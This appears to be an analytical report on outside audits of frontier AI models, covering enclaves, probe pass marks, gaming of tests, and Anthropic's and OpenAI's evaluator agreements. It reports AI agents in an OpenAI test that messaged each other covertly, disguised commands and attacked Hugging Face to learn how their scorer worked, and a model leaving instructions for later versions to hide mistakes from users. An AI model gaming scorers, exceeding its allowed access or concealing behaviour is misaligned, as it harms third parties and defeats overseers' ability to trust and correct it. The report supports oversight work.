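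Enclaves on GPUs have largely removed the speed problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Trask and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of a company's frontier-class proprietary model on another organisation's private questions in an enclave. They loaded Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite onto one NVIDIA H100 GPU and gave it prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Staff at AVERI, the auditing research institute, decrypted and judged the answers. A similar test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. In a 2024 trial, UK AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of data.

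Some of Google's code ran without inspection or restriction in the pilot because the engineers couldn't rewrite all of it using open software. AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but this gives an auditor less assurance when the cloud company is also the developer under audit. Using another company's cloud, or verifying the report independently, would be better.

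The pilot also produced only ordinary answers. Running a probe in an enclave requires no new kind of hardware, but the auditor's code would have to read the developer's activations, and a dishonest auditor could disguise weights as test results. The parties should therefore agree on the size and format of the output. They shouldn't reduce it to a single average, which is what the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues does, because averages hid two of the three saboteurs from the automated auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' game.

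*AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses that protection has to cover every step from encrypting the prompts to delivering the outputs. Enclaves can also be breached, and Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that exploit memory faults or information leaking from the hardware. Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers would make the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights.

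### Zero-knowledge proofs and a comparison

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run the auditor's prompt, and prove that the answer came from those weights. The auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

This is too slow to use for now. Jin and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove each token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about five days, and proving 1,000 such answers one after another would take about 14 years.

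| Safeguard | Hides the weights from the auditor | Hides the tests from the developer | Proves which model ran | Main limit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Yes | No | No | The developer has to build every operation |
| On-site room | Depends on the tools | Usually not | Only if the auditor can check the weights | Staff time, travel and vetting |
| Tests run by the developer | Yes | No | Only with added checks | Trust in the developer |
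| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size of model, and time for legal and code review |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes | Far too slow for large models |

A restricted interface or an on-site room is probably enough for an auditor who trusts the developer but needs unusual tools. An enclave is worth the extra effort when the auditor wants to reuse secret tests or can't rely on the developer's word about which model ran. None of these safeguards improves the test itself, so even if an enclave proves that a probe gave a score of 0.97, it doesn't prove that the probe detects deception.

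### A pilot in six parts

Seth and Sankarapu combine internal evidence, an enclave and fixed pass marks in a proposed pilot. It has six parts:

1. The developer makes a claim that the auditor can check on examples the developer hasn't seen. Their example is that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence. A linear probe predicts whether a prompt is one the claim covers. Activation patching identifies components whose removal makes refusals rarer. A comparison of checkpoints shows that the probe's direction or the components' role emerged during safety training.
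3. Before testing, the auditor or another independent body sets minimum pass marks. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, removing the components has to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference has to be above zero. The parties can agree on stricter marks but not on weaker ones.
4. The auditor repeats the tests in an enclave with the developer's published code, and logs any departure from it.
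5. The parties fix a computing budget in advance, such as one day on an H100, and report how much they used.
6. The auditor publishes a report whether it reproduced all, some or none of the evidence.

The third and sixth parts are the most useful because they prevent either side from changing a pass mark after seeing the results, and prevent a developer from negotiating an easy one or hiding a failure. The computing budget should scale with model size, because a model with ten times as many parameters usually needs about ten times as much computing for each token. A fixed number of prompts and patching runs would be a better measure than a day on one chip.

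Seth and Sankarapu expect enclaves to handle probes and small patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters now, but not full patching at 405 billion or more. Memory helps explain the difference. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB just to hold its weights, which fits on two 80 GB H100s, while a 405-billion-parameter model needs 810 GB, or 11 H100s. Trask and colleagues used one GPU and describe spreading a model over many machines as their next step.

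Even the lower range is partly an extrapolation. Seth and Sankarapu cite two papers for it. Schnabl and colleagues ran benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter model, and Jin and colleagues checked computations, mainly on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neither team ran a probe or a patching experiment. A pilot run today would have only two of its three kinds of internal evidence unless a developer also shared a suitable checkpoint for the before-and-after comparison.

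A model that refuses every request for help with biological weapons could still have a hidden objective, and auditors can measure refusals quite well from outputs alone. The example claim is therefore best seen as practice for the procedure, because behavioural tests can show whether the internal evidence is misleading.

Rerunning the developer's code catches invented numbers but not mistakes in the method. For example, an enclave would have certified the inflated detection rate that Cooney and colleagues traced to a deception probe's published code. The auditor should therefore also write a separate version of each test from its description alone.

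### What the pass marks let through

Seth and Sankarapu base the mark of 0.95 on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results for detecting deception, but the probe in the pilot's example is meant to recognise prompts about biological weapons. These are probably much easier to detect than deception, since they share obvious vocabulary.

A deception probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss half of the deceptive replies when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of honest ones. Suppose the probe's scores for honest and deceptive replies follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means the centres are 2.33 standard deviations apart. To flag only 1% of honest replies, the auditor has to put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest centre. That is also the deceptive centre, so half of the deceptive replies score below the threshold.

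The mark for patching depends on what the standard deviation refers to. If it is the variation between batches of prompts, larger batches make the test easier to pass. For a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, the standard deviation is:

√(0.98 × 0.02 / n)

With batches of *n* = 100 prompts, this is 1.4 percentage points, so removing the components has to lower the refusal rate by 2.1 points. With batches of 1,000, a fall of 0.7 points is enough. A model that still refuses 97.3% of harmful requests without the components doesn't depend on them much.

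The third pass mark is the weakest because random error would produce a result above zero about half the time even if safety training made no difference.

| Pilot's pass mark | A firmer version |
|---|---|
| Probe AUROC of at least 0.95 | A stated detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, on kinds of case the developer hasn't seen |
| A change of at least 1.5 standard deviations in refusals | A fall from 98% to below 50%, and a much smaller fall when the auditor removes the same number of random components |
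| A before-and-after difference above zero | A confidence interval that lies wholly above a minimum effect |

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose that a model writes 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags 95 of the 100 deceptive responses and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is:

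95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

Lowering the false alarm rate helps a great deal, if the detector can still catch 95% of the deceptive responses.

| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The number of flags would therefore make a poor pass mark. A model that never deceived would produce about 1,000 flags in this test, compared with 1,094 for the deceptive one. If the detector's false alarm rate on these prompts were 1.1% instead of 1%, the honest model would produce 1,100 flags and look worse than the deceptive one.

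The pass mark should instead apply to cases confirmed by a second check. Suppose this check correctly confirms 90% of the deceptive responses it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. About 86 deceptive and 50 honest responses would remain, so about 63% would be correctly flagged, and people could read all 136. An agreement could then specify that the model fails if reviewers confirm more than a set number of cases.

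Setting these marks can take more examples than an auditor has. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 95% of deceptive responses, an auditor needs 59 cases known to be deceptive with no misses, or 93 with one miss. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, the auditor needs about 30,000 honest responses with no false alarms. Auditors can easily collect that many honest responses, but cases known to be deceptive are scarce.

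### Training a model to pass

Once developers know the tests, they may train models to pass them. Seth and Sankarapu rely on the three kinds of evidence to make this harder, and think future standards should treat resistance to gaming as a main design goal.

The three kinds of evidence may offer less protection than they appear to, because one change to training could satisfy them all. Suppose a developer trains a model to represent obviously harmful requests along one direction in its activations, and to refuse whenever that direction is active. The probe will find the direction, removing it will make the model refuse less often, and neither the direction nor its effect on refusals will have existed before safety training. The model could still help anyone who disguises a harmful request well enough to avoid activating the direction.

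A developer might do this with good intentions, since a clear internal signal for harmful requests could be useful. The agreement should therefore require developers to disclose any training that used the model's activations or the auditor's kind of probe. The auditor can also fit new probes, choose the layers after the developer has submitted the final model, and include disguised requests the developer hasn't seen. An enclave helps because it lets the auditor reuse the same secret examples on the next model.

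Even without gaming, the three tests could share an error. If all the harmful prompts in the developer's examples mention pathogens by name, the probe may learn to detect those names. Removing the probe's direction could then stop the model from recognising the topic, and safety training on similar prompts could have strengthened that direction. All three tests would give the same result, although none had shown that the model recognises harm.

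Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a false claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If half of each test's errors come from a flaw that affects all three, such as badly chosen prompts, the chance is about 5%, or 50 times as high.

Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They reply that no single test decides the matter, and that agreement between different methods is still better evidence than any one method alone. They also want the pilot to include attempts to fool the tests, and its reports to state the uncertainty, so that readers don't take "the probe reproduced" to mean "the property is verified".

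That answer is reasonable, but the design could do more to make the tests' errors independent. Different people should write the examples for each test, and at least one test should use none of the developer's labels. The auditor should also run the whole procedure on a practice model with a known fault. If that model passes all three tests, the parties learn before the real audit that agreement among the tests means little.

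### How long the tests take

Reviewing flags takes longer than a short testing period allows. At ten minutes each, the 1,094 flags in the example would take one person 23 working days to read, or five people most of a week.

Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far short of the EU Code's 20 business days. The voluntary American framework of June 2026 gives the government access for 30 days before release, or about 21 business days. But in September 2026, UK AISI reportedly had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

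Charnock and colleagues think that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build special tools or repeat tests that failed. They can apply existing methods and find the more obvious problems. A short testing period limits the collection of internal evidence more than it limits ordinary prompting, because probes and steering vectors have to be fitted to the particular model.

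Much of the preparation can happen before the testing period starts. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck. The parties could work out the agreements and review the code using the developer's previous model, which would also give the auditor practice with the tools. The testing period should begin only when the auditor has successfully run a trial test on the new model, so that a broken interface doesn't use up a week of testing.

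Seth and Sankarapu imagine that by 2028 a 72-hour audit in an enclave could produce a certificate listing the probe's AUROC, the effect of removing the components, and the enclave's hash. Three days might be enough to repeat tests the developer had already prepared, but it wouldn't be enough to investigate an unexpected result or read a thousand flagged responses.

The drawback of a long testing period is that the developer may keep changing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the released version may differ too much from the one evaluators received 20 business days earlier. The agreement could reserve the last five days for the auditor to check the final version's hash, rerun the main probes on fresh examples, and repeat any test whose result had been close to the pass mark.

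## Writing the terms on scope, publication and independence

An auditor with four weeks of access to a model's activations can still produce nothing useful if the agreement covers the wrong model or lets the developer block the report. As recently as June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under such a veto. It received the raw chain of thought and a version without guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let some auditors publish without approval. What those auditors can examine and how much of their evidence they can show still vary widely.

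### A narrow investigation of a serious incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents each had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

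Goyal and colleagues cite the only outside investigation as an example of how little authority auditors have. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators' own account, confirms all of this but makes OpenAI look more cooperative. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free model access, and OpenAI eventually raised the speed of that access tenfold. OpenAI said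 that its own researchers couldn't query the main model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

OpenAI in effect made up for some of the missing access with more data and compute, the kind of exchange that Goyal and colleagues studied. The extra data and compute worked fairly well for reconstructing what the agents did, but couldn't show what they would have done in other circumstances, because nobody could change a message, rerun an agent and see whether it still joined the attack. Nobody outside could read or steer the model's activations, so the evidence was entirely behavioural. Some of it was also unreliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had disguised some of their commands.

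Disabling a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but the developer can still keep it available to investigators. An agreement could require the developer to keep a sealed, working copy of the model and its recent checkpoints for 90 days after a serious incident, and to let investigators run it under supervision. The Decoder reports that METR had already asked for similar access, so that outside experts could run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

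The investigators' seven questions left out some of the most important ones: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how the behaviour arose in training. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the other, on whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. That is a fair question, though the answer could make OpenAI's model look less at fault.

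OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. To avoid this problem, an agreement can define the scope as an event and its causes, and let the investigators extend the dates if they find evidence of earlier causes.

The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement places almost no burden on a developer and would benefit readers of any audit.

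Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

### What METR asks for

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The proposal itself, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, describes three assessments:

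- **Alignment:** What do a developer's internal incidents reveal, and could training be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment?
- **Control:** Could the developer's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- **AI research:** How much is AI speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

Internal evidence is most useful for the alignment assessment, because comparing activations across checkpoints might reveal that training taught a model to hide bad behaviour. The question about control depends more on monitoring records and on tests in which an agent tries to evade the monitors.

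One reason to publish evidence as well as verdicts is that the field is immature. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor can cleanly verify or falsify. If two competent auditors could read the same probe results differently, a certificate from one of them isn't worth much unless others can see the evidence behind it.

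### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced the terms for its outside evaluators the day after METR's proposal. It grades access and publication rights together.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
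| Third | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Tying publication to access this way is convenient for Anthropic but hard to justify in general. An auditor doing a narrow review sees fewer secrets, so letting it publish should be less risky. SecureBio may be an exception, because it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and some findings on that subject could be dangerous to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

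A right of approval is more powerful than it may appear, especially if a developer commissions several reviews. Suppose that a model has a serious fault and each of five independent reviews has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one review misses the fault is:

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

A developer that approved only favourable reports for publication could therefore almost always have one to publish. If auditors could announce each review when it began, readers would at least know how many reports had not been published.

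METR's terms are much stronger. Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can then describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing the material.

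Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently inside large banks. METR's daily work may look similar, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

### Whether the exclusions limit mechanistic evidence

Press accounts differ on whether METR cannot see certain information or just cannot publish it. The longer CNA story says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are "off limits". CNA's shorter story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes these as redactions from what METR publishes, and mentions only "certain model architecture details". UA.News also describes them as categories for redaction. Redaction seems more likely, since people with a risk team's tools could hardly avoid learning something about the architecture.

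A strict ban on seeing the architecture would rule out giving testers raw activations, because anyone who records them from every layer learns how many layers the model has and how long each list of activations is. Some internal evidence would still be available, because Anthropic could run probes and natural language autoencoders itself and return only the results. It could also compress the activations to a standard length and label layers by approximate depth. Activation patching would be harder to allow, because the tester has to specify which part of the model to overwrite.

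If the exclusion covers only publication, METR can run any test its access allows, but outsiders may struggle to repeat or judge the test. An auditor could still publish a good deal without revealing the architecture.

| Detail the developer may protect | What the auditor could publish instead |
|---|---|
| The layer that a probe reads, such as layer 40 of 80 | That the layer is about halfway through the model |
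| The component that a patch overwrites | The size of the effect, next to the effect of patching random components |
| The length of the list of activations | The probe's miss rate and false alarm rate |
| The model's raw reasoning | Marked paraphrases, and the number of passages behind them |

The exact details could go into a confidential annex for the next auditor with the same access.

METR's access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and this doesn't guarantee access to activations. Anthropic has published many results from probes and steering, but METR can use the tools behind them only if the risk assessment teams can, or if Anthropic separately grants METR access to them.

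Excluding customer data could matter more than excluding the architecture for some claims. For a claim that a bad tendency is rare in real use, the obvious evidence is customers' conversations with Claude. METR could look at how Anthropic's own staff use the model, but staff aren't typical users. Conversations from users who have agreed to share their data would be better, and an agreement should specify whether those conversations count as customer data.

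Legal privilege is a vaguer limit. When a developer's lawyers direct an incident investigation, some of the resulting records may be privileged. The developer could reduce suspicion by giving the auditor a list of the documents it withholds as privileged, with their dates and subjects.

### What redaction did to a report with deep access

METR's report of 5 November on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how broad redaction rights can weaken the evidence in an auditor's report. METR had about 11 weeks and what it called "unprecedented access to internal data", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence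 METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

For example, METR reported that it had seen no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Readers therefore have little means of forming their own view on an important question.

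Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details of what was driving the speedup were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

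The argument that disclosure could help other developers is serious for a report on the causes of faster progress, but it applies much less to most evidence about hidden objectives or test awareness. A competitor can't train a better model by learning that a deception probe missed 20% of planted lies. An agreement could therefore allow redactions on this ground only for information that would materially help someone build a more capable model, and a neutral expert bound by confidentiality could settle disputes.

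McCandlish described the work behind this report as separate from that of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Press accounts of the embedded team's terms don't list information that could speed up competitors among the restricted categories. If METR repeated the exercise under those terms, it might be able to show much more of its evidence, unless Anthropic interpreted "architecture" very broadly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

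OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms for all four.

| Assessor | Question | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Two reports |
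| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not specified | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests and transcripts | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
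| Goodfire | What do model internals reveal about problems in training runs? | Not specified | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says that the assessors publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each is narrower than "the model has no hidden objective". The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and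 unwanted behaviour from users, which is a reason to take the four claims seriously.

Activations would be most useful for the claim about detectable reasoning. Apollo had asked in May for outside evaluators to get activations as a minimum, but OpenAI's list of resources for the first stage doesn't name them. The list does include "the tools and computing power Apollo needs for independent testing", a phrase that could be read broadly. OpenAI can also restrict access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, so the wording leaves a lot to negotiate.

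Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for three days, Apollo would need the logs or a statement from OpenAI before publishing that. If OpenAI declined to give a statement, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule guards against careless remarks and faulty memories, but it needs a deadline, because a company could otherwise delay its answer until after the report came out.

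METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce published the fullest account of its terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it can ask for more access as it goes and that OpenAI will decide. It also says its final report will list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Reporting refusals gives OpenAI some reason to agree to sensible requests, though it remains free to refuse.

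The restriction on internal-only models is a serious weakness for pre-deployment testing, because every model starts out internal-only. Transluce will have access to at least one such model and will give the board's safety committee its unredacted findings, but it can't publish results about that model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal, so the same restriction would have kept much of the report on the attack's investigation from the public. A better clause would let the auditor publish when the developer releases the model, or sooner if the model causes a serious incident.

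### Goodfire's internal audience

Of the four agreements, only Goodfire's clearly focuses on model internals. It is also the least like an audit, because Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, and their assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements.

This could well make OpenAI's models safer, since a developer can fix a problem more easily during training than after it. But it gives outsiders no independent test of a specific safety claim, and Goodfire needn't say in its reports what its tools missed. The work may also make later audits harder, because a model trained using Goodfire's tools could end up with faults that those tools can't detect. A later auditor should rely on different tools where possible.

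Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even failed acquisition talks can give an auditor a reason to please a developer, so an agreement should require both parties to disclose payments, investments and any acquisition talks from roughly the past two years.

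### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce said in its announcement that its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

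Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised far more. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor. An agreement could help by protecting staff who give an approved auditor truthful information about matters within its scope.

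OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was sharing the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

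The critics are right that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. How much this matters depends on the claim being checked. Slack messages can't replace activations when the question is how often a model recognises a test. But Von Arx's point that employees help auditors find their blind spots applies to internal evidence too. An engineer who mentions that a model behaved oddly after a training change may save an auditor weeks of comparing the wrong checkpoints.

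None of the four agreements has the assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers a primary function of an embedded evaluator.

### Choosing auditors, settling disputes and leaving

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. Each member of Transluce's embedded staff also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a developer could use them to exclude a critic. It would help if the developer had to give written reasons for each rejection and the auditor could publish how many people were rejected.

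METR and Transluce accept no payment from developers for this work, although they do accept free computing. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but it makes auditors depend on donors and limits how many can take part. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and an independent body could assign the auditors. A developer that disliked an auditor's last report could not then replace that auditor with a more lenient one.

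The parties need to settle disputes about access or redaction before the report loses its value. Transluce starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which is separate from OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI. The parties could name an arbitrator in advance to decide any remaining disputes within five working days. Until then, the auditor should be free to publish everything that isn't in dispute.

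The agreement should also cover what happens if one side leaves. METR let companies withdraw silently from its pilot earlier in 2026, which may have made them more willing to try something new. But this is a bad rule for an audit that supports a public safety claim, because a developer could quietly leave as soon as the auditor found a problem. The agreement could instead require 30 days' notice and let the auditor announce the withdrawal and report what it had already found. The auditor should also be able to stop and say why if a developer refuses access that a claim depends on, so that nobody mistakes its presence for approval.

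### What keeps access voluntary, and what presses on it

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to admit auditors. Even the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated. The attack did add to other pressure on OpenAI. California has since sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

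OpenAI said its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

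These deadlines may lead to more audits without producing any internal evidence about models. OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". An auditor could assess those by checking who can approve a release, whether monitors were running and how the company handles incidents, without looking at any of the model's activations. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so contracts signed in December should let either side reopen the scope in February.

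Congress could make access compulsory but hasn't yet. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so they wouldn't apply until mid-2028 even if it became law in January 2027. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but all three bills would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

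Government evaluators wouldn't need a company's invitation, but they might publish less than METR does, as the reported halt to CAISI's capability reports suggests. A law that gave evaluators access to activations but kept their findings secret could improve government decisions while leaving everyone else to rely on the developer's account. A law that gives evaluators a right to inspect should therefore also require them to publish their findings, except for dangerous details.

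The one real advantage of voluntary agreements is that the parties can change them quickly. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Within days, METR had its right to publish. Lawmakers would have struggled to move that fast, and a statute written in 2025 might well have required only black-box tests.

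The same flexibility lets a developer offer deep access for questions it expects to answer well and narrow access for the rest. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to control what information leaves the company, but it rarely justifies letting the developer choose the question, the auditor and the published evidence all at once. A developer that wants to keep choosing the auditor could make the arrangement more credible by letting the auditor set at least some of the questions and having a neutral person rule on contested redactions.
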